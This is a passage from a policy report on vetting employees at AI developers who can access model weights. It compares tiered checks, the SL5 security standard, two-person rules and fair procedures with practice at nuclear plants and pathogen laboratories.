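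No entry on the US control list covers model weights, so Ying might be able to start in any of the three cities without an export licence. If the US government then issued another order like the one of June 2026, she would lose access in all three. Most of her British and French colleagues in London and Paris would also lose access, however thoroughly the company had vetted them.

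## Matching the depth of vetting to the access

European privacy law and California's rules on convictions both require employers to justify a check by its relevance to the job, and good security also starts with the job. A company can first work out the worst thing a person in each role could do before somebody stopped them, then choose the checks for that role and apply them to everyone in it, whatever their nationality.

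The vetting grade should depend on what a person's accounts and keys allow them to do, because job titles are a poor guide to access. A systems administrator who has never trained a model may be able to copy one, while a vice-president of marketing may have no access to anything sensitive. A role should get a higher grade if the person in it could cause permanent harm, such as the loss of model weights, or could act alone.

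### Two proposals for AI companies

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose three levels of vetting. Most staff would only have their export status checked and their names screened against restricted-party lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their foreign ties reviewed, much as the arms-export rules require. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and be vetted continuously, under criteria adapted from SEAD 4, the government's clearance guidelines.

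Their article is about foreign employees, whose access may violate export law. A company that applied the steps only to them would risk discrimination claims and would miss an American engineer paid by a Chinese university. Companies should also skip the export question for jobs that involve no controlled technology, as the Justice Department advises.

The middle step may cover too many people. Anthropic's staff already use an unreleased model heavily for everyday programming, so at a company like that, most engineers would need a review of their families and travel. It would make more sense to reserve that review for staff who can use a model without its safeguards. An engineer using an internal model with refusals and logging on can do much less damage than a tester who is allowed to turn the refusals off.

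The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* addresses a harder case, in which a developer close to automating AI research faces a state that will spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. Its five sensitivity levels run from ordinary office access to custody of model weights. The employer assigns a level to every position and reviews that level each year. It rechecks people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever someone moves to a higher-level position.

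Staff also take on more obligations as the level rises. At the bottom two levels they sign a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring. At the third they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fourth they must give notice of travel. Custodians of weights also accept restrictions after they leave. Any restrictions that went beyond confidentiality would be hard to enforce in California, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

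The levels differ less than they appear to. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's long clearance questionnaire. A developer would struggle to justify asking a receptionist to complete it, or rechecking her almost as often as a custodian. For ordinary staff, Khawam and Schnabel's light checks are the better model. The SL5 standard is more useful for the most sensitive roles, because it combines vetting with technical limits on what even a trusted person can do.

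The standard leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough against such an opponent. It also lists two other unsolved questions, which are how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring it calls for is feasible in states such as California and Illinois. A later version of the text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, sets out two paths. In the first, government investigators and adjudicators do the vetting under a formal partnership, which offers the strongest assurance but may need new legislation. In the second, companies run the five-level framework themselves, though they would benefit greatly from government information. For now, a developer without classified contracts can count only on the second path.

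According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice at AI companies falls short of the full standard. The task force hopes to make the standard achievable by 2028 or 2029.

### Nuclear plants and nuclear weapons

American nuclear plants have graded access for decades. The federal rule *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR) covers anyone who may enter protected areas without an escort. It also covers anyone who could use a computer to harm the plant's safety or security, even remotely. An administrator at an AI company is in a similar position.

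Before granting access, the plant must confirm the person's identity, question employers from the past three years, and review credit and criminal records. It must also talk to references who are not close relatives and arrange a psychological assessment. Everyone with access has to report worrying behaviour by others. A supervisor reviews each person every year.

The plant also has to vet the people who do the vetting. An AI company could easily forget to do this. Its security team may hold files on the debts, families and foreign contacts of hundreds of engineers, and a foreign intelligence service could use those files to choose which engineers to approach.

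Nuclear plants tell one another whom they have refused access. Applicants must disclose any earlier denial, and someone refused by one plant may not enter another, even under escort, without going through the full process again. AI companies have no such arrangement. A shared register would let them warn one another, but one company's mistake could then shut a person out of the whole industry. The nuclear rule reduces this danger by giving people the right to review and correct the information investigators collect.

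The Energy Department runs a stricter scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons or with the material most useful for making them. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* requires them to hold a high-level clearance and renew their certification every year. Each renewal includes a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, drug and alcohol tests and a security review. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. A private developer could not lawfully copy much of this.

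It could copy the step that comes before the checks. When managers want to add a job that the programme does not already cover, they must first analyse whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary, and must introduce those controls instead if they are practicable. The programme's future is uncertain, because the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* would attach a conditional expiry date to its rules.

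There is little evidence on whether either scheme stops insiders. Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, passed the checks and worked for contractors at several plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Officials found no sign that he had harmed a plant, and he may have become radical only later, so his case does not prove the checks failed.

The best long-term figures concern drugs and alcohol. Contractors test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which draws on about 35 years of results. Attempts to cheat make up 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year, and most involve a sample that did not come from the donor's body. Plants also send disguised samples to their testing laboratories and regularly find errors,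 including positive samples reported as negative.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened access controls after the attacks of September 2001, according to its *Access Authorization*. In June 2026 it proposed loosening some of them. Plants would randomly test most of their own employees at an annual rate of 25 percent instead of 50, but keep the higher rate for reactor operators, guards and others in critical jobs. More plants could also use a lighter programme, with no psychological assessment, where human actions pose less risk. An AI company has no comparable record for judging which checks it could safely relax.

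### Dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens adopted graded vetting after a long argument. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores, sent to news organisations and two US senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress then barred several categories of people from handling listed pathogens and toxins. The barred categories include people with serious convictions, unlawful drug users and, unless they are permanent US residents, nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. The FBI checks each applicant against these categories, and an approval lasts at most three years.

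A check like this looks for disqualifying facts in official records, so it would probably have cleared Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom the FBI eventually blamed for the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked on anthrax for two decades. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

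The FBI's accusation raised the question of whether every scientist working with these pathogens should go through something like the nuclear reliability programme. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended against such a requirement because it found too little evidence that these programmes reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on research. Two years later, a panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known about it.

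The panel had the advantage of hindsight. It did not examine how many scientists with similar histories had never harmed anyone, and a private employer could rarely obtain records of such histories. The FBI pointed out that Ivins spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed. If he was responsible, a rule requiring a second person in the room might have stopped him without anyone reading his medical file.

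The government settled on a compromise. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, known as Tier 1 agents, have had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Each laboratory chooses how to make these assessments. Work with less dangerous listed pathogens still requires only the FBI check.

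Security rules can make research more expensive. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) studied US research on anthrax and Ebola after the new laws and found that each paper cost two to five times as much as before. The study cannot isolate the cost of the personnel checks, because vetting was only one part of those laws and funding had also risen sharply, which can itself raise the cost per paper.

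### A company of 2,000

Suppose a California developer has 2,000 people with accounts on its systems, 300 of them contractors. It could divide them into four access tiers.

| Tier and access | People | Checks | Main legal condition | Rescreening | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Released products, office systems | 1,200 | Identity, right to work, past employers, sanctions lists | Employees choose their right-to-work documents | Sanctions lists when they change | 12 |
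| 2: Unreleased models with safeguards on | 520 | Tier 1, plus degrees and criminal records | Convictions only after a conditional offer, and only if they bear on the job | Every five years | 16 |
| 3: Training methods, hazardous results, lowered safeguards in sealed tests | 240 | Tier 2, plus foreign ties and outside income | Same questions for everyone in the role | Every three years | 12 |
| 4: Copying weights, removing safeguards from live systems, vetting files | 40 | Tier 3, plus a credit report and interviews with the person and their references | State exception for jobs with confidential business information, and new permission for each outside report | Every year | 4 |

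The false-flag figures assume that the checks wrongly flag 1 percent of people in Tier 1, 3 percent in Tier 2, 5 percent in Tier 3 and 10 percent in Tier 4. These rates are invented because no developer publishes real ones, but they rise with the number of questions, as real rates probably would. At these rates, the company would have to clear about 44 innocent people in the first round, compared with about 200 if it gave everyone the Tier 4 checks.

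The work per flag also differs by tier. A Tier 1 flag is usually a name that resembles one on a sanctions list, and a reviewer can often clear it in ten minutes. A Tier 4 flag may take days and involve questions about someone's family.

The estimate for Tier 3 depends heavily on how reviewers treat relatives abroad. If a quarter of the 240 people regularly phone family in a country of concern, and reviewers flag all of them, that question alone produces 60 false flags.

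The longer rescreening intervals follow the practice of nuclear plants, which update criminal and credit records every five years for most people and every three for those in critical jobs. The yearly review for Tier 4 resembles the Energy Department's. The credit report is the weakest item on the list, and the company could drop it without losing much.

Offices in London and Paris could use the same tiers but not all the same checks. The Paris office would have to leave out the credit report, and both offices could consult criminal records only as far as local law allows.

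### How tiers go wrong

Roles tend to drift into higher tiers because managers may have to answer for a theft if they grade a job too low, but only cause someone else more paperwork if they grade it too high. To limit this, the company can require managers to name the specific permission that puts a job in Tier 3 or 4 and explain why the person needs it.

Roles should also move to a lower tier when the risk falls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal would let builders of a new reactor delay the full drug-testing programme until they are about to load the fuel. At present they must start it when the fuel arrives, although fuel stored on site is no more dangerous than it was in transit. An AI developer could likewise take a team out of Tier 4 once it has published the weights the team was guarding.

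People also tend to keep access after the job that required it ends, which is how privilege creep begins. Nuclear plants keep a list of who may enter each vital area, and the manager responsible for the work has to reapprove the list at least every 31 days. Reviewing the 40 people in Tier 4 this way would take a few minutes a month. Permissions that nobody renews should expire automatically.

Vetting can easily miss contractors because another company employs them. Contractors at nuclear plants test positive for drugs more often than permanent staff, which is a reason not to assume that the two groups are alike, although drug tests do not measure the risk of espionage. A contractor's own firm may run the checks for a nuclear plant, but only the plant can grant access, and it must audit off-site checking services about once a year. An AI company could put the same terms in its contracts with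 data-labelling firms, cloud providers and recruitment agencies.

An escort can replace vetting for short visits. The SL5 standard allows a technician without top-level approval to repair equipment in the most sensitive areas if an approved employee stays with them and the company logs what they do. Escorting doesn't work for a remote contractor who logs in every day. The company has to vet the contractor for the tier or give them an account with no access to anything sensitive.

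### Narrower access and the two-person rule

Suppose 120 people at the company can copy the weights on their own. A review finds that 80 of them only need to run the model, so the company gives them an interface that does not expose the model's files. It could then vet the remaining 40 more closely or require two of them to approve each copy. If one person in 1,000 would steal the weights given the chance, the options compare as follows.

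| Arrangement | Chance that the group could steal the weights |
|---|---|
| 120 people can copy alone | 11% |
| 40 people can copy alone | 4% |
| 40 people can copy alone, after a check that keeps out 70 percent of insiders | 1.2% |
| Two of 40 must agree, with no such check | 0.08% |

The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes a second thief would be involved only by chance. In practice, an insider might recruit a friend, steal a colleague's credentials or find someone who approves requests without reading them. But even if the true risk were ten times higher, the two-person rule would still do better than the check. The company can make collusion harder by choosing the second approver at random and reviewing refused requests.

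The SL5 standard takes this approach partly because private vetting is weak against sophisticated opponents. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must authorise any operation on the weights. Two approved people must be present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive areas. The standard also limits the speed of the connection out of the systems that hold the weights, so that nobody could copy the weights out quickly even if other defences failed.

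These controls slow down research. Engineers could no longer write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, because all code there would need testing and a digital signature first. Training one model across several sites might become impractical. The two-person rule should not apply in emergencies, so that one engineer can shut down a dangerous model without waiting for a colleague.

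In return, fewer people have to answer intrusive questions. The 80 engineers who lost the ability to copy weights are no longer subject to a yearly credit report or interviews with their references. Narrower access does much less to contain what people in Tier 3 know about training methods, so the review of foreign ties starts at that tier.

### Removing access fairly

Suppose Lin, the engineer with parents in Chengdu, got the job and now works in Tier 4. In May she reports that her brother has joined a Chinese ministry that supports the country's AI industry. The company's written criteria, which it showed her when she was hired, list a close relative's work for a foreign government as a reason for a review.

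The security team suspends her access to the weights that day and moves her to other work on the same pay. The Energy Department's reliability programme also treats temporary removal as a precaution rather than a finding that the person is unfit. Removal alone is not a reason to cut pay or benefits, and the person must get written notice within five business days. This protection matters because the programme resolves any doubt against the individual. An employer that protects pay can restrict access on weak evidence without punishing someone who may have done nothing wrong.

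Lin's notice should state the concern specifically enough for her to answer it. She replies that she and her brother speak twice a year, that he does not know which team she works on, and that nobody has approached her. Someone other than her manager or the investigator who raised the concern should decide, and that person should not simply approve a software score.

Nuclear plants have to follow a similar procedure. They must tell people why they have lost access, let them add information, and give them an impartial internal review if they ask for one. Plants must also hand over the information behind the decision on request, though they can withhold the names of sources. People stay out of the sensitive areas until their review is over.

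The reviewer could restore Lin's access on condition that she reports any approach made through her brother. If the risk still seems too high, the company should look for a role in a lower tier before it considers dismissal. A transfer can still be unlawful discrimination. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee can challenge a transfer under Title VII if it caused some harm to the terms of their job, even if the harm was not significant. The company should therefore be able to show that it would have moved an American-born colleague with a brother in the same ministry.

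People sometimes lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If a court takes months to answer a records request, an engineer's yearly check may run late and her access may lapse. A nuclear plant is not allowed to record such a lapse as a denial, and once the check finds no problems, the plant must erase anything in her file that links her to the lapse. Without a rule like this, a later reviewer could take a clerical delay as a sign that she had been under suspicion.

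The company also needs a deletion date for each kind of record. Nuclear plants keep vetting files for at least five years after a person's access ends. California requires employers to keep application and personnel records for four years, after which a developer there could delete a rejected applicant's answers about foreign ties, unless a legal claim is pending.
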